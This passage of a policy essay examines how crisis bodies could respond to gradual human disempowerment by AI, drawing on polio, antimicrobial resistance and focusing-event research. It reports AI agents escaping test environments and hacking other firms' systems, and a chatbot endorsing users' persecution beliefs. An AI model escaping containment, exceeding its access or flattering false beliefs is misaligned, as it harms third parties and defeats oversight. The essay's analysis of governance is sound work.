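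A constant harm creates a dilemma at the sixth gate. Harm from a chatbot used worldwide is always present in several countries, so once assessors have noticed it, the condition for escalation is permanently met. If they escalate every time, the alarm soon becomes meaningless. If they decide not to, the harm comes to seem normal and they may fail to notice when it gets worse. The chatbot case therefore counts as a success only the first time, because a second assessment three months later would give the same answer whether the harm had halved or doubled.

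A permanent alarm can be useful. The WHO's long-running polio emergency still directs attention to a disease that governments want to eradicate. But health authorities can count polio cases and have agreed on a target of zero, whereas nobody has agreed how much emotional dependence on chatbots is too much. Gomez and colleagues would sound the alarm only when a harm moves abnormally far from an agreed level, as banks do with fraud losses.

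One study shows why the direction of change matters. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that Claude might distort what users believed, valued or did. In some conversations it endorsed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them, and in others it wrote whole personal messages that users seemed to send unchanged. Severe potential for disempowerment appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Gomez and colleagues cite figures showing that milder forms appeared in one conversation in 50 to 70, and that moderate and severe forms increased between late 2024 and late 2025.

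*Who's in Charge?* is the evidence in this test closest to gradual disempowerment, and Raymond Douglas co-wrote both it and *Gradual Disempowerment*. But it concerns individuals who hand over their judgement, and it measures potential rather than confirmed harm. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment, so a reporting system that relied on complaints would probably receive few about them.

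### What the alarm needs to know

An alarm depends on definitions of harm, which are of little use without data to check them against. Assessors can't rate a harm that has no agreed category, and an unrated harm can't cross a threshold. Rule-makers therefore tend to write thresholds for harms that already have definitions, such as deaths and property damage. In banking, the international Basel II standards sort operational losses into seven types, so that supervisors can compare one bank's losses with another's. OpenAI's signs of psychosis and Anthropic's "disempowerment potential" overlap, but nobody can add them up or use them to tell which company's product does more harm.

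Developers hold most of the data that would settle such questions, including conversation logs, the sources of training data and internal safety assessments. Gomez and colleagues found gaps in nearly every case and doubt that companies would give these records to an incident registry unless the law required it. OpenAI and Anthropic published their figures only once, and each in effect chose for itself what level of harm to tolerate. Developers also seldom learn what users do after a conversation, and a hospital that treats one of those users probably won't have a record of the conversation.

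Outsiders rely mainly on public databases compiled from news reports, which favour sensational stories and the English-language press. The best known, the AI Incident Database, groups together technologies from self-driving cars to chatbots. Simon Mylius of MIT FutureTech told TIME that this makes it "very, very difficult" to see trends. Gomez and colleagues note that reported discrimination incidents fell in 2025 without any evidence that discrimination itself fell. The records also poorly identify which AI system caused a harm. Gomez and colleagues compare them to a drug safety system that records only that "a medicine caused harm", without the product or batch number.

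### The economy and the state

The test covered only ten cases. Gomez and colleagues chose them to cover different kinds of risk, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. The two Russian cases overlap because the poisoning of training data was part of the wider campaign. The people who wrote the rule also applied it. Nearly all the cases were already notorious, so the test provides little evidence of how often the rule would raise false alarms.

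None of the ten cases involved people losing influence over an economy or a government. The closest is the Israeli targeting case, in which reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each of 37,000 targets, though the Israeli military disputes this. If the account is accurate, those reviewers were much like the ministry officials who sign decisions in batches. The assessors excluded the case because it was military. Otherwise it would have escalated because of the deaths, but the same 20-second reviews in a benefits office would have registered only if they had caused serious harm.

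The seventh gate comes closer to capturing harm that builds up slowly. Gomez and colleagues define a quantity, D, as the share of the change from the pre-incident state that nobody can undo, from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (permanent). Early on, assessors use the worst value that the evidence allows. They estimate D at four levels: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring the technology, and restoring society, including its institutions, markets and democratic processes. Gradual disempowerment would do its damage at the level of society. But assessors can't estimate D without a date before which things were normal, and there is no such date in the ministry's case.

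A painless loss of influence would probably not get through the gates of rules like these, since a harm with deaths, lawsuits and published figures barely did. But the loss wouldn't necessarily be harder to measure, because governments already collect figures on employment, wages and tax revenue without depending on AI companies for them. Measurements could also be less frequent. Gomez and colleagues consider the yearly risk assessments that EU law requires of very large online platforms too slow for spotting clusters of incidents, but a yearly assessment would be frequent enough for a change that takes five years.

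Defining harm would be the harder part. People agree that a chatbot-induced psychosis is a harm, but if labour's share of national income fell by half while every household grew richer, many voters and some economists would call it progress.

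## What emergency bodies can do about a problem with no single event

A crisis body might still help a ministry official who has no single event to report, because before any emergency it already has named contacts in each government, trained staff, agreed definitions, records of past incidents and scheduled meetings. If its staff noticed in a quiet year that several governments could no longer draft their own laws, they would know whom to ask abroad and have a meeting at which to raise it, while a country that had built nothing would first have to find out whom to call.

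### A habit of talking

Several American security specialists have made this case for the US-China channel. In *Before the first AI crisis*, which the Institute for Security and Technology published on the day the Washington summit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need "a habit of talking". Kelly had already helped to prepare for such talks. In *Ahead of Beijing*, published in May, he and Beall described quiet work in Shanghai and Beijing to test frameworks and build relationships, which they consider the foundation for serious dialogue about losing control of AI.

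The history of hotlines gives some support to the idea that crisis channels work better alongside routine contact. In February 2023, within hours of an American fighter shooting down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, on a crisis line. Wei declined to talk, according to the Pentagon, as reported in Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). Washington and Moscow, by contrast, used their Cold War hotline dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks. Differences in routine contact may explain part of this. Six months before the balloon incident, China had cancelled several regular military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. But one refused call is thin evidence, and Beijing might have refused it even if the talks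 had continued.

The cancelled talks included meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, in which U.S. and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* takes that agreement as a model for a standing dialogue on AI. Officials would develop shared definitions, routinely exchange information about risks and domestic governance, set up notification procedures and review incidents. They could work on definitions and exchange information for years without an incident. Similarly, logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* calls for regular non-emergency exchanges to keep the channel "operationally warm".

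The conditions that keep such talks going, however, may also exclude a slow loss of control from the agenda. Godek and Elmgren find that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in it. The logogram proposal would restrict the channel to technical information about incidents. Asking how many of the other side's laws AI now drafts would go beyond that scope into domestic politics. The exchange on domestic governance is probably the best place to raise the issue, because each side could explain how its agencies check AI-written rules without admitting to a problem. Even then, most participants would be diplomats, officers and cybersecurity specialists. Few of them would know how to interpret a falling labour share, though they would recognise a stolen model at once.

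### Planning for capabilities instead of forecasts

Contacts and meetings might also be worth having because they are useful in many different crises. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, tested that idea in a pilot for the same Arcadia Impact taskforce that worked on the eight-gate escalation rule. They object to governments' usual method of ranking risks by likelihood and impact and then planning for those at the top. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. In capability-based planning, which defence planners have long used, planners start with what a government must be able to do and consider how many different futures would require it.

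The team collected just under 30 scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. To get variety, they chose three yes-or-no characteristics for each class and looked for scenarios that fit each of the eight combinations. For loss of control, the characteristics were whether only a few actors have the AI, whether the harm is tangible and whether AI has begun to improve itself. They also listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a deployed system.

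Raters then considered one capability in one scenario at a time, asking whether the scenario created a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also scored from 1 to 3 how much it would help and how much damage its use would do. Ranking the capabilities from the resulting table requires a decision rule. A cautious government might count every capability that helps without doing severe harm, while another might count only those that change the course of a crisis.

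Two forms of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under nearly every counting rule. The important exception was when the team counted only capabilities that would change the outcome. Containing deployed systems then ranked first, at 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in 4%. Coordination therefore seems to help somewhat in most crises but to decide the outcome in very few.

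The researchers treat even this ranking as tentative, since they rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities themselves, each at most twice. Their choice of scenarios also limits what the study can show about a gradual loss of control. Where possible they preferred clear trigger events or tangible harms, because these make it easier to say when a crisis begins, and they cite *Gradual Disempowerment* for this. The pilot therefore shows that coordination is useful across many kinds of crisis, but not whether it is useful without one. For one scenario about concentrated power, "Winning the AGI Race", they found no indispensable capability. They thought that either their list had a gap or this was "a problem that is not acute response at all".

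The instructions to raters help explain why. Governments have a reason to monitor and verify before anything fails, but they have a reason to contain, repair or restore only afterwards. At each point in a scenario, raters ask whether a well-meaning government that already had the capability would know, and agree, that it should use it then. In the imaginary ministry, the answer for monitoring is yes in the first year. The answer for containment is never yes, because in the second year there is nothing to contain, and by the fifth, switching off the system would stop people's benefits.

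Mengesha and colleagues recommend two steps that take few resources, naming a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking which contacts with AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators already exist. A government could just as easily name an institution to watch for a slow loss of control, although the pilot does not propose it. If nobody does, the scenarios on the list will shape what staff learn to look for. Terrorism accounted for 12 of the 15 scenarios that American emergency planners drew up in the mid-2000s, and those scenarios continued to shape the country's list of required capabilities long after the threats had changed.

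### An emergency in its thirteenth year

Polio is a test case for whether emergency powers can help with a long-lasting problem. *Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative* recounts that the international eradication campaign began in 1988, and that in 2012 the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states meet, called its completion a "programmatic emergency". WHO formally declared an emergency on 5 May 2014. WHO (2014) explained that the virus had almost stopped crossing borders between January 2012 and early 2013, but that by the end of 2013, 60% of cases resulted from international spread. In the first four months of 2014, normally a season of low transmission, the virus spread from Pakistan to Afghanistan, from Syria to Iraq and from Cameroon to Equatorial Guinea. The committee of experts was comparing the present with an earlier, better period.

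Vaccination campaigns were already under way, so the declaration mainly added pressure on governments and rules for travellers. WHO told all ten infected countries to have their head of state or government declare a national emergency. Pakistan, Cameroon and Syria, which posed the greatest risk of exporting the virus, also had to ensure that residents and long-term visitors received a vaccine dose between four weeks and 12 months before travelling abroad, and give them certificates to prove it. A country could drop these measures after 12 months without exporting the virus, or after six if it could document thorough eradication work. The other seven only had to encourage travellers to get vaccinated. Emergency status also allows a faster response and the release of emergency funds, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (2023).

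Some of this met resistance from the start. In *Polio Travel Restrictions*, Jooma (2014) pointed out that the people who carried the virus out of Pakistan had mainly travelled by land. He thought that vaccinating everyone who flew was punitive and probably useless, and blamed the rule on donors' frustration over missed targets.

The committee is supposed to reassess the polio emergency every three months and has met 46 times. In October 2020 it thought the risk of international spread might be at its highest since 2014, according to the WHO Bulletin's *Public health round-up*. CGTN (2023) reported that in 2023 the committee acknowledged concerns about how long the emergency had lasted and considered whether WHO should issue standing recommendations instead. The health regulations allow these for continuing risks, and WHO issued them for COVID-19 and mpox after ending those emergencies in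 2023. The committee decided it was too early to do the same for polio. In March 2024 it recorded the same concerns about the emergency's length and renewed it again, according to a later *Public health round-up*.

WHO's polio emergency committee unanimously backed another extension of the emergency in 2026, according to The Kabul Tribune's *WHO Extends Global Polio Emergency as Afghanistan and Pakistan Remain Endemic*. The committee met on 14 May, as WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records, but WHO did not publish the outcome until 25 August. That delay was longer than the three months for which each set of recommendations is valid. The committee met again on 30 September, and in November TravelHealthPro's *Polio* (2026), a British advice page for travellers, still presented the emergency as current.

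An emergency whose renewal takes more than three months to announce has plainly lost some urgency. It is harder to tell whether it has lost its effect. Clare Wenham, who studies global health policy at the London School of Economics, says there is no robust evidence of what a declaration changes, and that she and her colleagues have sought funding for such research for years. Wild polio paralysed 359 people in 2014, six in 2021 and 99 in 2024. The polio emergency remained in force throughout, so a government could not have learned of the fall and rise in cases from the emergency's status alone.

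The committee's classification of countries was more informative. It sorts them by whether they are infected and whether they are exporting the virus. After its September meeting, the status of 21 countries and territories had changed, which can alter the vaccination advice for travellers. If an AI body ever had to keep a declaration in force for years, a graded list like this would probably be more useful than the declaration itself.

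Ending an emergency also carries risks. WHO ended its first mpox emergency in 2023, when cases had fallen in Europe and North America but a new strain was starting to spread in Central Africa. It had to declare a second emergency the next year, which it lifted in September 2025. *Sustaining Mpox Surveillance, Research, and Care Integration in a Post-PHEIC, Resource-Constrained World* (2026) reports that surveillance had meanwhile shrunk, so the fall in cases was "partly a function of how hard the system is still looking". If monitoring depends on an emergency declaration, it may shrink or stop when the emergency ends.

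Polio supports the claim that standing capacity is useful. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Closing the final gaps* reports that Judith Diment of Rotary International, speaking at the World Health Assembly in May 2026, credited the eradication programme with surveillance, laboratories and rapid response that strengthen health security more widely. The Initiative also says that polio staff and equipment helped with COVID-19 testing and vaccination in the eastern Mediterranean. But these assets came from a campaign that had its own budget and was already 26 years old when WHO declared the polio emergency. Polio also has many events, since every newly paralysed child is one. It therefore shows that an emergency can continue for years after its trigger, but not that one could begin without a trigger.

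### A million deaths a year and no emergency

Antimicrobial resistance is much closer to an ongoing condition. Bacteria and other microbes evolve to survive the drugs people use against them, and each course of treatment adds a little to resistance. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned of the problem in 1945. No single prescription causes a crisis, just as no single contract made the ministry dependent on AI.

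An international research project estimated in The Lancet in 2022 that bacterial resistance to drugs directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019 and played a part in 4.95 million. The lower figure counts deaths that would not have occurred if the same infections had responded to drugs. The higher one counts deaths that would not have occurred if the patients had not been infected at all. In 2024 the project put the figures for 2021 at 1.14 million and 4.71 million, and forecast that resistance would directly cause 39 million deaths between 2025 and 2050. Doctors often can't say whether resistance killed a particular patient, and assessors faced the same problem with chatbots and psychosis. The researchers instead compared large groups of patients, which is possible only because hospitals and laboratories keep records that outsiders can pool.

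WHO has never declared antimicrobial resistance an emergency. Under the International Health Regulations, an emergency must be an extraordinary event, and resistance is not a single event and is no longer out of the ordinary. Sudden outbreaks can also fall short of this standard, as Middle East respiratory syndrome, a new disease, did in 2012 and 2013, according to *Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) has Declared Twice in 2014*. Emergency measures would also be poorly suited to resistance. They are temporary recommendations, often about travellers and goods, and airport certificates would do little about bacteria that already live in every country.

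The deeper obstacle may be that an emergency over drug resistance would have no clear end. WHO can end the polio emergency when the virus stops spreading, but microbes will go on evolving resistance for as long as people use drugs against them. Governments would need to agree on a level of resistance at which the emergency was over, and they have not done so. In 2011 Didier Wernli and colleagues argued in PLoS Medicine that the International Health Regulations could still cover particular outbreaks, such as the arrival of a dangerous new resistant strain. That reading is reasonable, but it would leave out most of the deaths. When governments amended the regulations in 2024, they added a "pandemic emergency" above the existing level but no special status for slow harms.

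The international response to antibiotic resistance has been slower and more ordinary than an emergency response. In 2015 the World Health Assembly adopted a global action plan and asked every country to write its own. WHO set up a surveillance system the same year, and the number of countries reporting to it rose from 25 in 2016 to 104 in 2023. The system found that one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 was resistant to antibiotics. In a declaration at the United Nations in September 2024, governments promised to cut the 4.95 million deaths associated with resistance by 10% by 2030 and sought $100 million to help countries pay for their plans. They also called for an independent panel to be set up in 2025 to assess the evidence. An interagency group had recommended such a panel in 2019.

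The record on antimicrobial resistance is mixed at best. The global plan came 70 years after Fleming's warning. By 2024, 178 countries had written national plans, but only about 11% had set aside money for them, and governments that miss the 2030 target face no penalty. Still, researchers can now estimate roughly how bad resistance is and whether it is getting worse, which they cannot yet do for people's influence over their governments.

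Most of this work also came from the permanent side of WHO, which sets standards, collects statistics and convenes health ministers every year. The US-China incident channel has no permanent side like this. A better precedent for an AI body would be an organisation that handles emergencies as one of several jobs.

### Which functions need an event

Of the six functions of a crisis body, detection and convening work best when there is no single event. Laboratories report drug resistance rates even in years without a crisis, and officials can meet on a fixed date just to discuss trends. But detection staff who look for sharp changes from the previous month would have to record levels and compare them over many years.

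Emergency bodies can also still learn from a problem with no single event, but they need different methods. An accident investigator reconstructs what happened on a particular day, while the Lancet researchers estimated what would have happened to millions of patients under other conditions. Someone studying the ministry might compare it with a similar one that had kept its drafters.

A duty to notify by a deadline doesn't work when there is no single event to report. Routine reporting can replace it, as it has for antimicrobial resistance. Governments will probably find this easier to accept, because a country that submits its figures every year along with everyone else isn't admitting to a problem. But nobody abroad is obliged to read routine figures promptly.

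It is uncertain whether an emergency body could declare an emergency over a gradual problem. Polio has a count of cases and an agreed end point, while antimicrobial resistance has only the count. A gradual loss of human control currently has neither, so a body that wanted to declare an emergency over it would first have to persuade its members to choose a measure and a limit.

Emergency response helps least with such problems. In an outbreak, emergency teams can isolate patients and send vaccines within days. Reducing antimicrobial resistance, if it is possible at all, takes fewer prescriptions, cleaner water and new drugs, which health, farm and finance ministries have to deliver over many years. Similarly, an emergency team could not restore the imaginary ministry's skills for it. The ministry would need to recruit and train people to draft regulations again, and keep giving them real work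 even though the software did it faster and more cheaply.

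## Sudden events within a slow loss of control

A gradual loss of control might produce emergencies of its own. Suppose that in the ministry's sixth year the company supplying its AI goes offline for a week, and claimants go unpaid because none of the remaining staff can decide a claim by hand. Officials could report a time, a place and a cause, so a crisis body would have a specific event to respond to. The outage would also reveal how dependent the ministry had become through five years of modest changes. But the easiest response would be to hire a second supplier, which would restore payments and leave the ministry as dependent on AI as before.

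### How events change policy

*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 account of policymaking as three streams that mostly flow separately. The first consists of problems competing for officials' attention, the second of policies that specialists have developed and want adopted, and the third of politics, meaning the public mood, interest groups' demands and the balance of parties in government. When the streams meet, a window opens for a while and advocates can get their policy onto a crowded agenda. Officials learn about problems partly from statistics, but Kingdon thought that statistics often needed "a little push" from a focusing event, which could be a disaster, a powerful symbol or even a policymaker's personal experience.

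The political scientist Thomas Birkland narrowed the idea in *After Disaster* (1997), a book on the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden, relatively rare, and harmful or suggestive of possible future harm. The harm is or could be concentrated on an identifiable place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. He calls such events "potential" because nobody knows beforehand whether one will change anything. Birkland (2018) still holds that Kingdon's original version was too broad.

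The condition about timing matters because officials who learn of a failure before the public does can repair it quietly or prepare an explanation. The ministry's slow change fails both this condition and the one about suddenness, since the officials who sign the batches would know about it years before anyone else. The week-long outage would meet both conditions.

Slower problems can still reach the agenda. DeLeo and colleagues, Birkland among them, checked COVID-19 against the definition and found that it fully met only the condition about harm. It was rare but not sudden, it spread worldwide, and health officials knew of it before the public did. Yet it drew far more attention from Congress and the New York Times than SARS, Ebola or swine flu had. They suggest that people responded more to milestones, such as the 100,000th death, than to the daily count. When a steadily worsening figure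 passes a round number, it may therefore draw attention somewhat as a sudden event does.

The attention led Congress to pass eleven laws on the pandemic between March and August 2020, which paid for relief such as testing, business loans and unemployment benefits. None of them reformed institutions to prevent a similar crisis. The study ended within the pandemic's first year, so it does not cover later reforms.

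The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but other events produce little more than attention. School shootings dominate the news but seldom change the law, because rival groups flood the debate with their own accounts of the problem. An argument over AI and jobs would probably go the same way. Research that DeLeo and colleagues cite also suggests that single events tend not to open windows for policy change, and that policy changes once people have experienced several.

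### Crises that creep

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) uses the term "creeping crisis" for a threat to shared values or vital systems that builds over time, shows itself in smaller incidents and never gets an adequate response from the authorities. Such a crisis has no clear beginning or end. Examples in the paper include antibiotic resistance and the accumulation of personal data by companies and governments. A gradual loss of human control fits the description closely.

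In two of their cases, a death prompted political action that years of warnings had not. AIDS had been killing Americans for years, but the Reagan administration began to treat it as a full-blown health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. Dutch experts had long warned about drug gangs, but politicians did not prioritize the problem until an assassin killed the lawyer Derk Wiersum outside his Amsterdam home in September 2019. The public could picture both victims, whereas there is no such victim when a civil service can no longer draft its own laws.

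An event can also relieve the pressure to act. When authorities deal with a symptom successfully, attention may fade while the threat keeps growing. Boin and colleagues add that a society may recognise a creeping crisis and choose to live with it, treating only the occasional outbreak, because many people depend on its cause, such as cheap antibiotics. These ideas are untested starting points for research, but the point about dependence is especially worrying for gradual disempowerment, where dependence is a large part of the harm. As the harm gets worse, the case for treating only the outbreaks gets stronger.

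### Governing AI after a crisis

Chatham House made the fullest case for using a crisis to govern AI in its March 2026 paper, which begins by describing a deadlock. The United States sees no reason to bind its AI industry by treaty. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to model weights and training processes. Companies have far more money than the governments that might regulate them. The paper concludes that rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. A crisis could create those conditions by shortening the time for decisions and weakening those who would block them. The researchers expect that a crisis would produce rules of some kind, and that governments without a plan would have to accept rules written by others, though they do not hope for one.

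The evidence comes from three earlier crises, including the financial crisis of 2007–08, which wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset values. Central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers, the G20 group of large economies became the main forum for economic policy, and governments turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board. New international rules, Basel III, made banks hold more capital. Financial surveillance had failed to prevent the crash, but the institutions that responded already existed, every major economy was suffering, and experts understood how the trouble spread. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules.

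The second case is WannaCry, a program that encrypted files and demanded payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It hit over a third of trusts in Britain's National Health Service, which cancelled appointments and lost £92 million. A security researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a domain name. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but little international governance followed, because no institution had jurisdiction or a mechanism ready.

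COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts and perhaps 19 to 36 million by estimates of excess deaths, but it led to few lasting international arrangements for dealing with similar threats. Chatham House blames disputes over the virus's origin, distrust of experts, a weakened WHO and competition for vaccines.

The paper attributes the success of the 2008 response to four conditions: harm that affects the major powers alike, capable institutions already in place, agreement about what has happened, and someone with the authority to act. Three cases chosen for their variety cannot establish such a list, and the paper concedes that people still dispute how well the 2008 response worked. Still, the conditions are plausible, and a slow loss of control would meet none of them. Countries would lose influence at different speeds, and some would look like winners. No institution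 is responsible for dealing with it, experts disagree about whether it will happen, and the people with authority to act might be relying on AI for advice about whether to do so. Climate change, the paper's other cautionary tale, is a closer match.

An event within the decline, particularly a narrow one, would do better on all four counts. Chatham House expects responses to technical crises in single sectors to be easier to coordinate than responses to broad disruption. But an agreement reached after a narrow crisis would probably be just as narrow, which limits its use against gradual disempowerment.

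### The case for not waiting

Chesterman and Hall (2026) take the opposite view in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*. They suggest that the first AI crisis might be a cyberattack, a financial shock, a biological incident or a "labour-market rupture", and that governments that wait for it will already have failed. Both were involved in the United Nations' advisory body on AI, and they published the article on 6 July 2026, the week governments met in Geneva for the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

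Chesterman and Hall propose an international AI agency that would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, and help governments learn to regulate. It would not license every model. Committed states could found it without waiting for the United States and China, though both would be indispensable in the long run. They think governments should make use of the current public worry about AI before it fades.

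Chesterman and Hall do not explain how an agency without the two leading powers would change anything inside those powers, so they leave unresolved the deadlock that Chatham House describes. On sudden catastrophes the two positions are closer than they sound, because Chatham House also wants governments to prepare in advance. They differ more over a slow loss of control. If no crisis comes, a treaty drafted for the day after goes unused, whereas an agency would still have gathered evidence. Chesterman and Hall therefore have the better argument for a problem that may never cause a crisis, or may cause one only when people can no longer do much about it.

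### Events a slow decline might produce

A slow decline could suddenly become visible in financial markets. Automated trading and lending systems might react to one another until a market freezes, and Chatham House lists cascading AI failures in finance as a possible crisis. Such a freeze would meet every part of Birkland's definition, and regulators would know whom to contact. It would also show whether banks still employ people who can price a loan without software. But regulators would be more likely to ask why the systems failed and then demand better ones.

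A losing party in court might also discover that the judge signed a judgment drafted by AI, and that some of the precedents it cites do not exist. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes a similar case, involving the airline Avianca, in which a lawyer filed a brief containing invented material. The lawyer bore the professional penalty, and the AI system that produced the errors went on operating. A judge's superiors might likewise reprimand the judge and order a rehearing. Checking how many other judges had signed AI-drafted judgments would reveal much more about human control. An election could produce a similar scandal if voters learned afterwards that one company's AI had written the winning party's programme and advised the officials who settled disputes over the count.

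The most revealing event would be a public service stopping when its AI failed, because this would directly expose the service's dependence on AI. Chatham House imagines several major AI providers failing at once and bringing down banking, health care and food distribution. WannaCry was a mild precedent, since hospitals lost access to patients' records. Yet the British reforms that Chatham House describes concern the response to cyberattacks, not how long a hospital should be able to treat patients on paper.

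### The agents that escaped their tests

A real AI shock came in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had broken out of their test environments and hacked other companies' systems (The Jerusalem Post, *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests*). OpenAI's agents got into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

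Politicians reacted quickly. By 23 July, members of the House of Representatives had a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). In August, 51 House Democrats signed letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic for explanations and calling for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI told Congress that it was building an automated shutdown capability, according to *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026), which also noted that Brussels had been able since August to order a model off the EU market. OpenAI then urged Congress to pass mandatory safety rules based on what models can do, according to *OpenAI calls for binding national AI safety framework* (The News International,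 2026).

A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted developers to be liable for damage, saying "if you break it, you pay for it". The day before, an advocacy group had sued OpenAI, seeking a court order to bar its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the suit meritless. Liu (2026) describes the hearing and the lawsuit in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, and reports that senators disagreed over whether slowing AI would give China the lead. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that witnesses also discussed how to harden government computer systems.

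The incidents drew attention, but the remedies concern how to stop a misbehaving model, keep it out of other systems or make its developer pay. None would measure how much the economy or the state relies on such agents. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) went furthest by calling for an evaluation of systemic failures, though it still dealt with rogue agents.

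The incidents are a weak test of how governments would treat dependence on AI, because they exposed poor containment, not dependence, and the response addressed that problem. A kill switch still raises the issue of dependence indirectly, since a government can use one only if people can manage without the model it shuts down. Anyone drafting a kill-switch law therefore has a practical reason to ask which hospitals, banks and ministries would stop working too.

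### Why the event may never come, or may mislead

The imaginary outage helps only if failures become public. Niu argues that an administration using AI may absorb errors into its internal processes, so that fewer reach the public even if just as many occur. Niu calls this danger "chancellorization", after the ministers of imperial China. Emperors kept the right to decide but could not read every report, so power passed to the people who sorted and drafted the papers. Under the Tang dynasty, eunuchs began as messengers who carried military documents past a slow civil service, and came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. An official history recorded that their power eventually exceeded the chancellor's. AI systems that retrieve documents, summarise them and draft decisions now have a similar position between officials and the files.

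Niu tested part of this with data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, comparing each country's score on the UN's index of online public services with whether the AI Incident Database recorded any incident there the following year. When a country's score rose by 0.1 on the index, which runs from 0 to 1, its chance of having a recorded incident the next year tended to be about ten percentage points lower. The estimate is imprecise. It rests on 80 observations and only just passes a lenient test of statistical significance. A second method gave a somewhat firmer result but could use only six of the countries. The number of incidents per head showed no relationship with the index.

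The figures cannot show that failures were just as common but hidden. Niu accepts this, noting that a state that solves its problems and one that conceals them would both have few recorded failures. The figures are also only loosely linked to AI in government, because the index measures online services rather than AI, and the database covers every kind of AI product, including many that no government uses.

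Two scandals support the argument better than the statistics do. Robodebt was an automated Australian scheme that raised debts against welfare recipients and left them to prove that they owed nothing. In the Netherlands, rigid enforcement of the rules on childcare benefits led to systematic errors. Both countries had highly digital administrations, and in both the harm built up for a long time before the public took much notice. Still, both scandals came out, and the Australian one led to a royal commission. People who had received a wrongful demand for money could complain to a journalist or a court, whereas the ministry's claimants get correct decisions sooner than before and have nothing to complain about.

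A sudden event, if one came, might draw money and staff away from the slow problem. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that institutions guided by attention spend on visible crises even when they know that slower problems matter more. Each crisis uses up emergency funds and pulls analysts off long-term work. People who can forecast slow risks leave because of the constant interruptions, and eventually the institution cannot plan ahead. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if governments adopt the usual remedies, such as ways to contest AI decisions. Those dates depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts for real governments. The claim about analysts is more persuasive, because governments do move staff to emergencies.

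Fixing a sudden failure can also worsen the gradual loss of control. After its outage, the ministry would probably buy a backup system, and perhaps another AI to monitor the first. Service would become more reliable, and officials would have even less reason to learn to decide claims themselves. OpenAI's automated shutdown capability may be a sensible safeguard, but it also gives a machine a decision that a person might have made.

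### What a crisis body would need to have ready

Opportunities to act pass as attention moves on, so a crisis body would have to do most of its work beforehand. Chatham House recommends keeping draft agreements with a fixed core and parts that negotiators can swap to suit the crisis. It cites as a precedent a 2016 deal under the ozone treaty to phase down chemicals called hydrofluorocarbons, for which an American-led draft had been ready for years. Chatham House also recommends limits and breach procedures agreed in advance, private channels between officials, joint investigations of causes, and exercises in which people practise explaining a crisis to the public.

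Most of the technical tools on that list, such as kill switches and rapid-response teams, are for stopping sudden harm. To use the same opening against a slow loss of control, investigators would also need to ask after every serious incident whether people could have done the work without the system, and whether they could have done so five years earlier. Answering the second question would require records from before the incident, such as how many staff could do the work unaided and how often they overruled the system. Without those records, an outage would show that the ministry depended on the system, but not that its dependence had grown. Somebody would also need authority to keep the inquiry open after service returned, because the supplier and the minister would both want to close it.

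A body would also need a remedy to propose, since in Kingdon's account the chance to act on a problem usually passes if no policy is ready. One option is to require essential services to show in regular exercises that they can run for several weeks without AI, at a reduced level if necessary. For high-stakes decisions, Niu proposes that systems log the evidence they leave out, that officials have to pause and give reasons before approving a draft, and that each draft come with a written case against it. All of these measures slow an administration down, so few governments would adopt them without a crisis.

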